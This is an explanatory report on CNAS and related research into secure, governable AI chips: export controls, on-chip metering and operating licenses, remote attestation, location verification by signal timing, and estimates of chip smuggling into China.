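# CNAS on secure, governable chips as a basis for enforceable limits on AI

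## Why CNAS authors ask whether limits on AI can be checked

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that studies defense and foreign policy. Since 2022, several of its researchers have asked whether governments could enforce limits on artificial intelligence (AI), and much of their answer concerns hardware. Companies train the most capable AI models on AI chips, specialized data center processors that they buy in the thousands. Few firms can make these chips, and unlike software, each chip has a physical location. Governments can restrict chip sales, and might one day require chips to have features for verifying their location and activity.

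The most immediate use for such chips is to enforce export controls, the US rules that forbid the sale of certain chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a license for it. Some of the same authors think the chips could later be used for verification, in which one party to a rule or agreement checks that another is keeping it.

### The authors

Paul Scharre has written the most on the arms control side of the question. He served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, then worked on weapons policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. He was CNAS's director of studies in 2022 and had become its executive vice president by January 2026, according to his CNAS biography. Megan Lamberth, his co-author on arms control, is a former associate fellow at CNAS.

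Three other people wrote the 2024 report "Secure, Governable Chips", which proposes ways for chips to help enforce rules about their own use. Tim Fist came to CNAS from an AI hardware company, Fathom Radiant. He now directs emerging technology policy at another think tank, the Institute for Progress, whose profile of him still lists him as an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Onni Aarne comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), CNAS's partner in the report. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes him as the institute's research lead for compute policy, while IAPS's own page lists him as a consultant. Caleb Withers has continued to write for CNAS. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) discusses how the United States should manage AI risks.

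CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, so it has no position for or against an AI treaty with China. A notice in the CNAS edition of Scharre and Lamberth (2022), *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, attributes the content of the center's publications to their authors alone. According to the same notice, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, partly funded the report.

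### Chips and export controls

Training a leading model in 2023 took thousands of AI chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks at a time. Lamberth and Scharre give this figure in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2023 article in the *Texas National Security Review* that revises the 2022 report. They add that the computing power, or "compute", used to train such models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Rising costs had already shut most academic researchers out of the largest projects.

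The supply chain for the chips has a few chokepoints. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands hold about 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, which gives the US government leverage over factories abroad. In 2020 it cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from advanced chips by restricting what factories in Taiwan could make with American equipment. In October 2022 it used the same method to stop high-end AI chips from going to China at all.

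The United States still bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent time on them in other countries, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires data centers to have a license to use controlled chips if they provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for the chips themselves in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials see a risk that buyers there will pass them on.

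### When arms control works

Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 report has a long appendix of attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to modern bans on land mines. They use this history to ask why a few attempts succeeded when states usually just compete. They conclude that success depends on how much states want a limit and whether they can make it hold.

How much states want to limit a weapon depends on how they weigh its military value against what Scharre and Lamberth call its "horribleness": the suffering it causes, its harm to civilians, or the danger that it will set off a crisis. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective. Chemical weapons do have some military use, since they force enemy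 troops to wear gas masks that make it harder to see and shoot, but for most states the suffering they cause and the fear of retaliation in kind outweigh it. Scharre and Lamberth give that fear more weight than law, since countries have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings.

Whether a limit can hold depends on four further conditions. The limit must be clear, which is why "no gas" has lasted better than rules that allowed bombing some targets but not others. States must also be able to obey it. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, but German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and the restraint collapsed within weeks. Each side must be able to see whether the other complies. Finally, an agreement is more likely to hold if it needs fewer countries. Strength in one condition can make up for weakness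 in another. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had very complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and governed what each side built in peacetime, when the pressure to defect is lower.

AI does badly on several of these counts. It is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than the submarine, and most military uses will be mundane, such as predicting when a truck needs repair. Banning all military AI would be like nineteenth-century states promising not to industrialize, so Scharre and Lamberth rule it out. But those states did agree to limit particular industrial products, including exploding bullets and poison gas, without trying to control chemistry. Scharre and Lamberth think narrow limits on particular uses of AI could work the same way.

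They also warn about rules for technology that is still changing. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned gas released from projectiles, but Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters, which the wording did not cover. In their view, limits agreed in advance work better when they are based on a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details.

### Why software is hard to inspect

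During the Cold War, each side could use satellites to count much of the other's arsenal, but satellite images reveal little about AI. A bomb that picks its own target may look exactly like one that does not, because the difference is in the code. Inspectors could ask to read the code, but a military that shows its software to a rival may also reveal how to defeat the weapon. Even a perfect inspection quickly goes out of date, because a state can install new software on a whole fleet after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build missiles.

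Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways around this. One is to accept intrusive inspections and strengthen them, either with devices that continuously monitor the software for changes or by fixing the permitted code in hardware. They call inspections a weak option until somebody solves the problem of software updates. In 2023 they also noted that a routine upgrade on the eve of a conflict could set off an alarm and look like cheating.

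A second approach is to limit something visible instead of the software. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. States could also regulate conduct, such as how an uncrewed ship behaves near other vessels. Regulating conduct works only where others can observe it, which excludes the use of AI in nuclear command and control.

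The last option is to restrict the chips, which Scharre and Lamberth treated cautiously in 2022. They questioned whether very large training projects were worth their cost and how long the trend would last, and pointed out that better efficiency might spread the same abilities to people with less hardware.

### The turn to hardware in 2023

By May 2023, after GPT-4 had appeared, Lamberth and Scharre had changed their emphasis. The journal article describes large models as increasingly general systems with some abilities that could help a cyber or biological attack. They now called restrictions on large-scale compute "particularly attractive" because these can work even if some chips are smuggled. A few chips are not enough to train a leading model. In June, Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy's *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023) that AI had spread easily until recently,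 but large models were concentrating power in the companies that could afford the hardware. He wrote that the global balance would depend on whether AI ended up concentrated like nuclear weapons or widespread like smartphones.

The recommendations that followed were mostly about American policy. Lamberth and Scharre wanted the US government to hold back China's production of advanced chips, track controlled chips to keep them from banned buyers, and make developers report large training runs. They also wanted Chinese firms to stay dependent on American technology so that the United States could still cut them off. These aims conflict, as Lamberth and Scharre partly concede, because a country that loses access to foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own.

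Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge that controlling chips is much less effective once a model exists, because running a model takes far less compute than the enormous amount needed to train it. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the message board 4chan in 2023, and developers had released open equivalents of GPT-3 after 14 months. Lamberth and Scharre therefore also called for export controls and security rules on trained models.

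### Two cases: autonomous weapons and training runs

The framework gives quite different results for a rule on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, than for a cap on the size of training runs.

Limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, though in other ways these weapons look like a traditional subject for arms control. People can readily see what is horrible about them, and fear of retaliation could restrain their use. But an army could switch a drone from human control to autonomy with a software update, and chip controls would not help much, because a finished model can run on modest hardware. A ban on all armed small drones would be far easier to check, but armies would have to give up a useful weapon to make the rule checkable. Many countries would also have to agree, because many can build small drones.

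A cap on training has the opposite traits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and verify the restriction by tracking chips. The limit would be a compute threshold, a clear line set by the total number of operations used to train a model. Few countries would have to agree at first, the rule would apply in peacetime, and monitors would be watching large buildings full of scarce equipment.

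The cap is weaker on the Hague problem, because a count of operations is a technical detail that goes out of date. Lamberth and Scharre cite research on image recognition in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If large models improved at that rate, a developer could match the results of a training run three years later with a sixteenth of the compute. A cap meant to block the same ability would have to fall by the same factor, so someone would need the authority to keep lowering it.

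Checking may also expose strategically valuable information. An article in War on the Rocks, using a US–China duty to declare large training runs in advance as its test case, argues that each gain in assurance carries this risk, and that efforts to protect the information bring the uncertainty back. Companies add a difficulty that older treaties did not face. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) observes that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules for them.

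A cap's greatest weakness, though, is that states may not want one. It would limit a technology that governments value for their economies as well as their armies, and whose dangers are harder to picture than a gas attack. In Scharre and Lamberth's terms, a training cap is more feasible than a rule on autonomous weapons but probably less desirable to the states that would have to accept it.

These views date from 2022 and 2023. Scharre has continued to write about autonomous weapons and American standards for military AI, but the May 2023 article is his latest detailed case for hardware as a means of arms control.

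### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the idea in principle. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, which published the article in July 2026, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. Their main argument is political. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in models and chips, so it gains from anything that slows the leader. They argue that verification would not solve this, because detecting a violation does not guarantee a response. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty and did nothing.

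Scharre's framework offers a partial answer because it does not depend on good faith or courts. The Soviet Union was hostile and had no independent courts, but it still kept some limits because each side knew the other could resume building. The same threat could support a training cap, but only if the cheated party found out early enough to catch up. The 2022 and 2023 texts do not say how fast detection would have to be.

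The answer is weaker on military value. Dodge and Hochberg say that several governments regard advanced AI as essential to their power, and they put the chance of a treaty that really limits autocracies at essentially zero. Scharre and Lamberth also rank military value above every other factor. If both governments come to see the most advanced AI as decisive, Scharre and Lamberth's own framework predicts that a cap will fail or, at best, resemble the nuclear treaties, which limited the number of weapons but left both arsenals in place.

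The technical part of the objection is less persuasive. Dodge and Hochberg call AI arms control a category error, since the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section making this argument, with their editing.) Scharre and Lamberth agree that one model can serve both kinds of use, and they reject a general ban for that reason. Dodge and Hochberg go further and say that computing time, talent and electricity can't be inspected or capped. Yet they would prefer that the United States deny China chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". To do that, officials would have to know where the chips are and who is using them, and an inspector checking a cap on training would need much of the same information.

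In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg cite such cases as proof that no treaty could be enforced. The same enforcement gaps would undermine the unilateral controls they recommend, as long as the government cannot tell where a chip has gone after its sale.

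## How a chip could report on its use and be made to stop

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers propose that chips supply some of the evidence that officials lack after a sale. The chips would do this through on-chip governance mechanisms, which are secure features of a chip, or of the hardware attached to it, that help check or enforce rules about its use. These mechanisms would support both verification, which lets a chip's user prove a claim about their work without handing over the data behind it, and operating licenses, which let an authority stop the chip. A government could require verification without licenses, and most objections to the design are about licenses.

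### The parts of the design

The central part is a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) and other software are genuine and up to date, and blocks the chip from operating if they are not. Phones already do something similar; iPhone hardware, for example, prevents people from installing unauthorized applications.

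The check on updates matters because researchers keep finding flaws in complex software. Users can normally decline an update, and anyone trying to evade the rules would decline it to keep a version with a known flaw. Under the CNAS design, a chip with outdated firmware would stop working until its owner installed the update. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest that officials could also use software updates to put changes to export regulations into effect.

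Verification relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. A developer could run a program inside it, for example to count the operations in a training run or to check which dataset was used to train a model, and only the result would leave the TEE.

The result reaches the verifier through remote attestation, in which the chip sends a distant party a cryptographically signed statement proving its identity and what software it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how this would work for counting computation. Before any measuring starts, the chip generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and shares the public one. It signs each measurement with the private key, and the verifier uses the public key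 to confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody changed it on the way. The statement also has to identify the software that produced the measurement, because a program written to misreport could sign a false number.

In theory, developers could prove the same things with software alone, using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm a claim without seeing the underlying data. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* says these methods are currently far too expensive for AI, and warns that monitoring without secure hardware leaves many cheap ways to tamper.

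The operating license is a digital key that the owner must renew periodically for the chip to keep working. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue it, and could withhold it if the owner had obtained the chip by violating export controls or if the user refused a legally required check.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a license that expires after a set amount of computation instead of a set time. A meter on the chip counts down, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows. The issuer would sign each license to prevent forgery, number it to prevent reuse, and tie it to one device to prevent copying to another. Intel already sells a comparable service, On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who buy a license.

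*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues for building an off-switch into the chip itself to protect against theft and diversion. Samar Ansari's engineering review of such proposals, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), describes one design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt a piece of essential circuitry. Ansari writes that together the blocks would add less than 1 percent to the area of Nvidia's H100, but doubts that blocks so small leave enough room for defenses against physical attack.

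### Counting to a threshold

In October 2023, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Ansari finds that these rules rely on developers' own figures, and that no regulator has an independent technical way to check them.

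Suppose an AI chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40 percent of that capacity. A cluster of 10,000 such chips then performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips takes about 29 days. Each chip contributes only 10^22 operations in the smaller cluster and 10^21 in the larger one, so the verifier has to add up thousands of reports to tell whether the cluster has reached the threshold.

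Each chip might send one signed statement a day with its identity, its firmware version, a label for the training run, and the number of operations it has performed since the last statement (about 3.5 × 10^19 in this example). The verifier would check the signatures, discard duplicates and keep a running total of operations for each label. The model, its training data and its code would stay with the developer.

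The total depends on what the meter counts. O'Gara and colleagues relay an argument for counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because they are fairly easy to track and harder to tamper with than other measures. But clock cycles show how long a chip has run, not how much work it has done. A regulator who assumed that every chip ran at full capacity would conclude after 116 days that the 10,000-chip cluster had reached the threshold, when it had completed only 40 percent of the operations needed to reach it. The regulator would therefore also need a utilization figure it could trust.

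Unregistered chips are a bigger problem. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips but registers only 60,000. After 29 days the registered chips have reported 6 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold, although the whole run has reached 10^26. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting, since every report the regulator received is genuine, and conclude that a verifier must also know which chips make up the cluster. One solution is to encrypt the traffic between chips and give the keys only to chips on an approved list, so unlisted chips cannot join the run.

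That would not expose a separate cluster built entirely from smuggled chips, or from older ones without the security module. Aarne, Fist and Withers therefore say governments would also need some inspections and a way to track who owns data center chips. Developers might also split one run among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory be passed off as 58 separate runs of 10^22, with each chip reporting its use accurately but under a false label.

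### How much protection a chip needs

Most security features on commercial chips protect the owner from outsiders, but the owner of a governable chip may be the attacker and has physical access to it. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear being discovered.

In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. An example might be a cloud company that operates in an allied country and has to report large training runs. Signed firmware, prompt repairs and attestation of the kind already on the market could be enough in this setting.

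In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but do not want to be caught. This calls for tamper-evident chips, which show lasting traces of interference. These chips deter attackers only if inspectors occasionally check them.

Openly adversarial attackers spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. A seal that reveals tampering does not deter them, so the chip must be tamper-proof, meaning that attempts to interfere with it fail. For instance, it might erase its keys when somebody opens the case. Smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors are in this situation. Some export control enforcement may therefore need stronger hardware than an agreement between rivals who let each other's inspectors in would need.

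The CNAS report suggests introducing the features in stages. Companies could first put an early form of operating license on chips through a firmware update, as an extra precaution for already planned exports to places where diversion is likely. They would then make chips tamper-evident, and harden later generations until inspections mattered less. The government would pay outside researchers to look for flaws, and would allow exports to riskier places only as the security features improved.

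Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate that leading companies could solve the main technical problems in 18 months to four years. Ansari cites their further estimate that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If companies had begun in January 2024, they would finish between mid-2029 and early 2032. Every chip sold without the features in the meantime would be harder to govern.

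### What chips could do in 2024 and can do now

Much of the technology was already on sale in 2024. The CNAS report notes that Google remotely checked that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centers, and that many online games used a security chip to detect cheating. Nvidia's H100 had a trusted execution environment (TEE), keys fused into the chip at the factory, a startup process that verified signed firmware, and remote attestation. It also had counters for operations and data transfers, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them, so their readings would be weak evidence if the chip's owner were hostile.

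Wired (2024) also reported a working demonstration of usage control. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, and the startup Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model. AI chips still lacked both a license that could stop the whole chip and strong physical protection against their owners.

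The H100's protected mode also covered only one chip at a time, so it was little use for attesting a training run on thousands of chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, now extends the protection to the entire rack and encrypts the links between the chips, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. The rack is now in full production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported that Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are among the cloud companies adopting Nvidia's protected mode.

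A run on 10,000 chips would still fill about 139 of these racks. In a June talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a way to extend the protection across several machines. They also listed unsolved problems, including inconsistent implementations, gaps in standards, and the difficulty of binding parts together so that nobody can swap in a substitute.

Verification has advanced because companies that rent computers want to keep their models and data secret from data center operators. A regulator could use the same technology. There is no similar commercial demand for a license that can stop a chip its owner has paid for.

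### How later researchers rate the design

Aarne, Fist and Withers thought that moderate effort could close most of the gaps, and that physical security was the main difficulty. Later researchers agree about the difficulty but are less sure that anyone will solve it soon. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) finds only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. AI chips are hard to seal because their heavy cooling and fast connections to neighboring chips have to pass through the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues add that much of the research on hardware security concerns small devices such as smart cards, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. Sealed cases would also make repairs harder, and in a cluster of thousands of chips even rare false alarms could interrupt training.

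*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium, with a timeline of one to five years. It rates the feasibility of secure chip identities, which every signed report depends on, as high, with a timeline of one to three years.

Ansari's April 2026 review places 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, export controls and physical inspections. On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and hardware off switches still need research and development, and are among the mechanisms that a treaty with many members would need most. Nobody had yet manufactured either of the two leading metering designs or tested them against physical attack.

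The mismatch is partial, because Ansari also counts inspections as a core part of treaty verification, and inspectors could start now. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and the researcher took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. The low rating for TEEs rests partly on the one-chip limit, which Vera Rubin has removed.

Ansari largely supports CNAS's intermediate stage of protection, recommending tamper-evident chips over a search for perfect tamper-proofing. A state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari worries more that someone could compromise a chip during design or manufacture, because the flaw would then spread through an entire production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection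 and recommends several layers, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips.

Other proposals would rely less on the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes monitoring equipment that governments could add to existing data centers, in principle using off-the-shelf components. Guards and inspectors would make sure the equipment was correctly installed, and signing keys and seals would never be the only defense. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains the reasoning behind this approach. A state that wants to cheat secretly will hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. If the loss would be ten times the gain, any chance of detection above 10 percent is enough. The same reasoning favors tamper-evident chips, but detection alone does not deter an owner who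 is willing to cheat openly.

### The objection to an off switch

For a chip's owner, an operating license is a remote off switch that someone else controls. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator had just summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. Nvidia therefore also had reason to reassure officials.

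Reber argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and helps hackers, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting the government read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it was never widely used.

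Aarne, Fist and Withers anticipated part of this objection. They write that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors, because verification can rely on the TEE to keep sensitive data private. They would apply the mechanisms mainly to the data center chips that export controls already cover, with at most limited versions on consumer graphics cards.

This is persuasive as a defense of verification. Nvidia itself offers attestation to customers who want proof that a machine is trustworthy, as *Confidential AI Solutions* explains. A developer could use the same method to report an agreed figure to a regulator.

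The answer is much weaker for licenses, because it addresses secrecy but not control. A regulator can stop a chip without seeing any of the owner's data, and an owner who knows all about the switch is still subject to it. Jai Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, warns of function creep, in which governments extend a tool beyond its first purpose. Her example is facial recognition, which police may adopt to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. Mandatory updates add to this worry, because whoever controls the firmware could attach new conditions to a chip years after its sale. The CNAS report presents this flexibility as an advantage. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, since many states will not accept a foreign government holding such power over their computers.

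The power to stop chips would also attract attackers. O'Gara and colleagues warn that intruders could turn enforcement mechanisms against legitimate users. Even without an attack, a long outage at the license issuer could idle data centers that had broken no rule. Longer licenses would reduce that risk but weaken enforcement. With a 90-day license, someone who seized a cluster of 100,000 chips just after renewal could complete three training runs of 10^26 operations each before the license expired. A license that limited the number of operations would prevent this if each chip had fewer than 10^21 left, because the cluster could not finish even one run. But honest owners would have to return to the issuer more often and would depend on it more.

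## How a chip's location could be checked

A location check requires much less of a chip than metering or an operating license does. The chip has to prove its identity and reply quickly, and it keeps working if it fails the check. Tim Fist arrived at this proposal over three CNAS papers, the first of which relied on people handling the chips.

### From mailed chips to timed replies

Fist wrote CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) with Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS. They note that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no record of where exported chips should be, and they recommend a chip registry and random inspections. BIS would pick chips from the registry, and the owners would have to mail them to a nearby US government office by a deadline too soon for them to bring a chip back from China.

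The sample could be small because BIS would only need to detect large-scale smuggling. Suppose smugglers have taken 10,000 of 1 million exported chips. Each random inspection has a 1 percent chance of selecting a missing chip. If S is the number of exported chips, N the number smuggled and p the desired confidence of selecting at least one missing chip, BIS needs ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S) inspections. For 90 percent confidence, it needs 229, or about 460 a year if it repeats the inspections every six months. Fist and Grunewald estimated that a full program would cost about $11 million a year. They also wanted stricter customer screening for large orders and checks on buyers by governments in Southeast Asia. They proposed about $57 million a year in extra funding for BIS, part of which would pay for the inspections.

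CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which Fist wrote with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, says companies could introduce timed country-level location checks immediately, while most other on-chip mechanisms need more research. It recommends public funding for that research, common security standards, and export licenses that depend on a chip's features. Officials would normally approve sales to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if the chips had secure location checks and normally refuse them otherwise, which would give chipmakers a commercial reason to add the feature.

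In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist returned to the subject in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* and judged manual, one-off checks insufficient. They describe a case reported by The Information in which a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips through a Malaysian shell company. A broker rented space in a Malaysian data center and kept the chips there for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them, after which the chips went to China.

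Location checks are one of six recommendations in the 2025 paper. Chip designers would add the checks through a firmware update, and BIS could make regular proof of location a condition of export. Companies would screen buyers more carefully and notify BIS when more than 100 controlled chips changed owner or location abroad within three months. Intelligence agencies would share leads on smugglers, and Congress would reward whistleblowers and raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million.

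### How many chips smugglers move

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a simulation that repeatedly draws random values from ranges they chose based on press reports and their own searches of Chinese online marketplaces.

The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy chips from resellers and pass them to vendors in China. Grunewald and Fist assume between 38 and 150 such vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. In the second, up to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. Each orders between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and diverts at least 40 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist give a 75 percent chance that only the first route was in major use, a 20 percent chance that both were, and a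 5 percent chance that the framework is wrong.

The estimate of how many chips are smuggled depends heavily on how many a typical vendor sells. Seventy vendors would sell about 14,000 chips a year at 17 a month each, or 840,000 at 1,000 a month. To reach the median estimate through these vendors alone, each would have to sell about 167 a month. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply an average nearer 17, but they also include single deals of more than 2,000 chips, and the largest operations may have escaped notice. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that they probably underestimate the difficulty of smuggling, because they modeled how it could succeed.

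Epoch AI's later *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000, so the low end of this estimate is better supported than that of Grunewald and Fist's.

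### Timing a reply

The check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with its private key, as in remote attestation, and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time between sending and receiving. If t is the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal, the chip's distance d from the landmark can be at most:

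d = v × t / 2

The signal travels to the chip and back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance the signal could cover in the response time. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there on either assumption. Any time the chip spends signing its answer adds to the delay, which can only raise the calculated maximum distance.

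A slow reply alone can't show whether a chip is near or far, because internet traffic often takes roundabout routes. If the same chip answered in 60 milliseconds, it could be up to 6,000 km away at fiber speed, a range that includes both Shenzhen and Singapore itself. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, who set out the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, found that a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, while one from Seoul to Bratislava, nine times as far away, took 349.

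Brass and Aarne also give an example that uses a landmark in Osaka. Measured ping times put a chip in Tokyo within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. Ping times for a chip in Shanghai show only that it is within 4,848 km, so it fails the check and officials would have a reason to investigate. These limits assume that signals travel at the speed of light in fiber. If the check instead assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to 1,400 km, which is far enough to include Shanghai, so an honest owner would fail. In their experiments with real ping times, the stricter assumption seemed to cause such failures often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

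More landmarks would reduce the problem. IAPS estimates that several dozen would cover the world, with most of the effort going into places near restricted countries. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the city within about 1.4 milliseconds. A chip in São Paulo could take much longer to answer and still pass.

GPS is a poor alternative because satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The signals are also easy to fake, and researchers have done it with about $200 of equipment.

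### How an owner could cheat

Delaying the replies makes a chip look farther away, so it cannot help the chip pass the check. An owner would gain more by speeding them up. A leased private line avoids the congestion of the public internet and could deceive a system that estimates distance from ordinary traffic. It would not defeat the formula above, since light travels no faster in a private fiber. Radio or laser links through the air could defeat a limit based on the speed of light in fiber, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

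The weaker part of the method is identifying the chip. Someone who extracted the private key from a chip in Shenzhen could copy it to an ordinary computer in Singapore, and that computer would pass every check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says location checks would be much more trustworthy if owners could not extract the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recognizing a chip by physical quirks of its hardware, which are harder to copy than a stored key.

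An attacker could also take over the landmarks and falsify their measurements. IAPS cites an experiment in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Brass and Aarne therefore do not expect the method to stop a determined state. They compare it to a spam filter, which catches careless senders and makes evasion harder for the rest.

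### Tests and CSET's assessment

Researchers have already built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). A separate test, in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), timed replies from a GPU in a cloud data center and checked the timings against the true site and 11 false ones around the world. The timings were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the false ones, but could not rule out the other two.

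The most thorough evaluation so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared inspections in person, by mail and by video with inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspection and geolocation based on timed replies passed. Inspection by mail, the cheap option in Fist and Grunewald's 2023 plan, failed on security.

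The CSET team then compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies, Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* This is strong evidence for choosing timed replies over inspections, but it does not show that either method is worth its cost. Feldgoise expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the added expense would deter.

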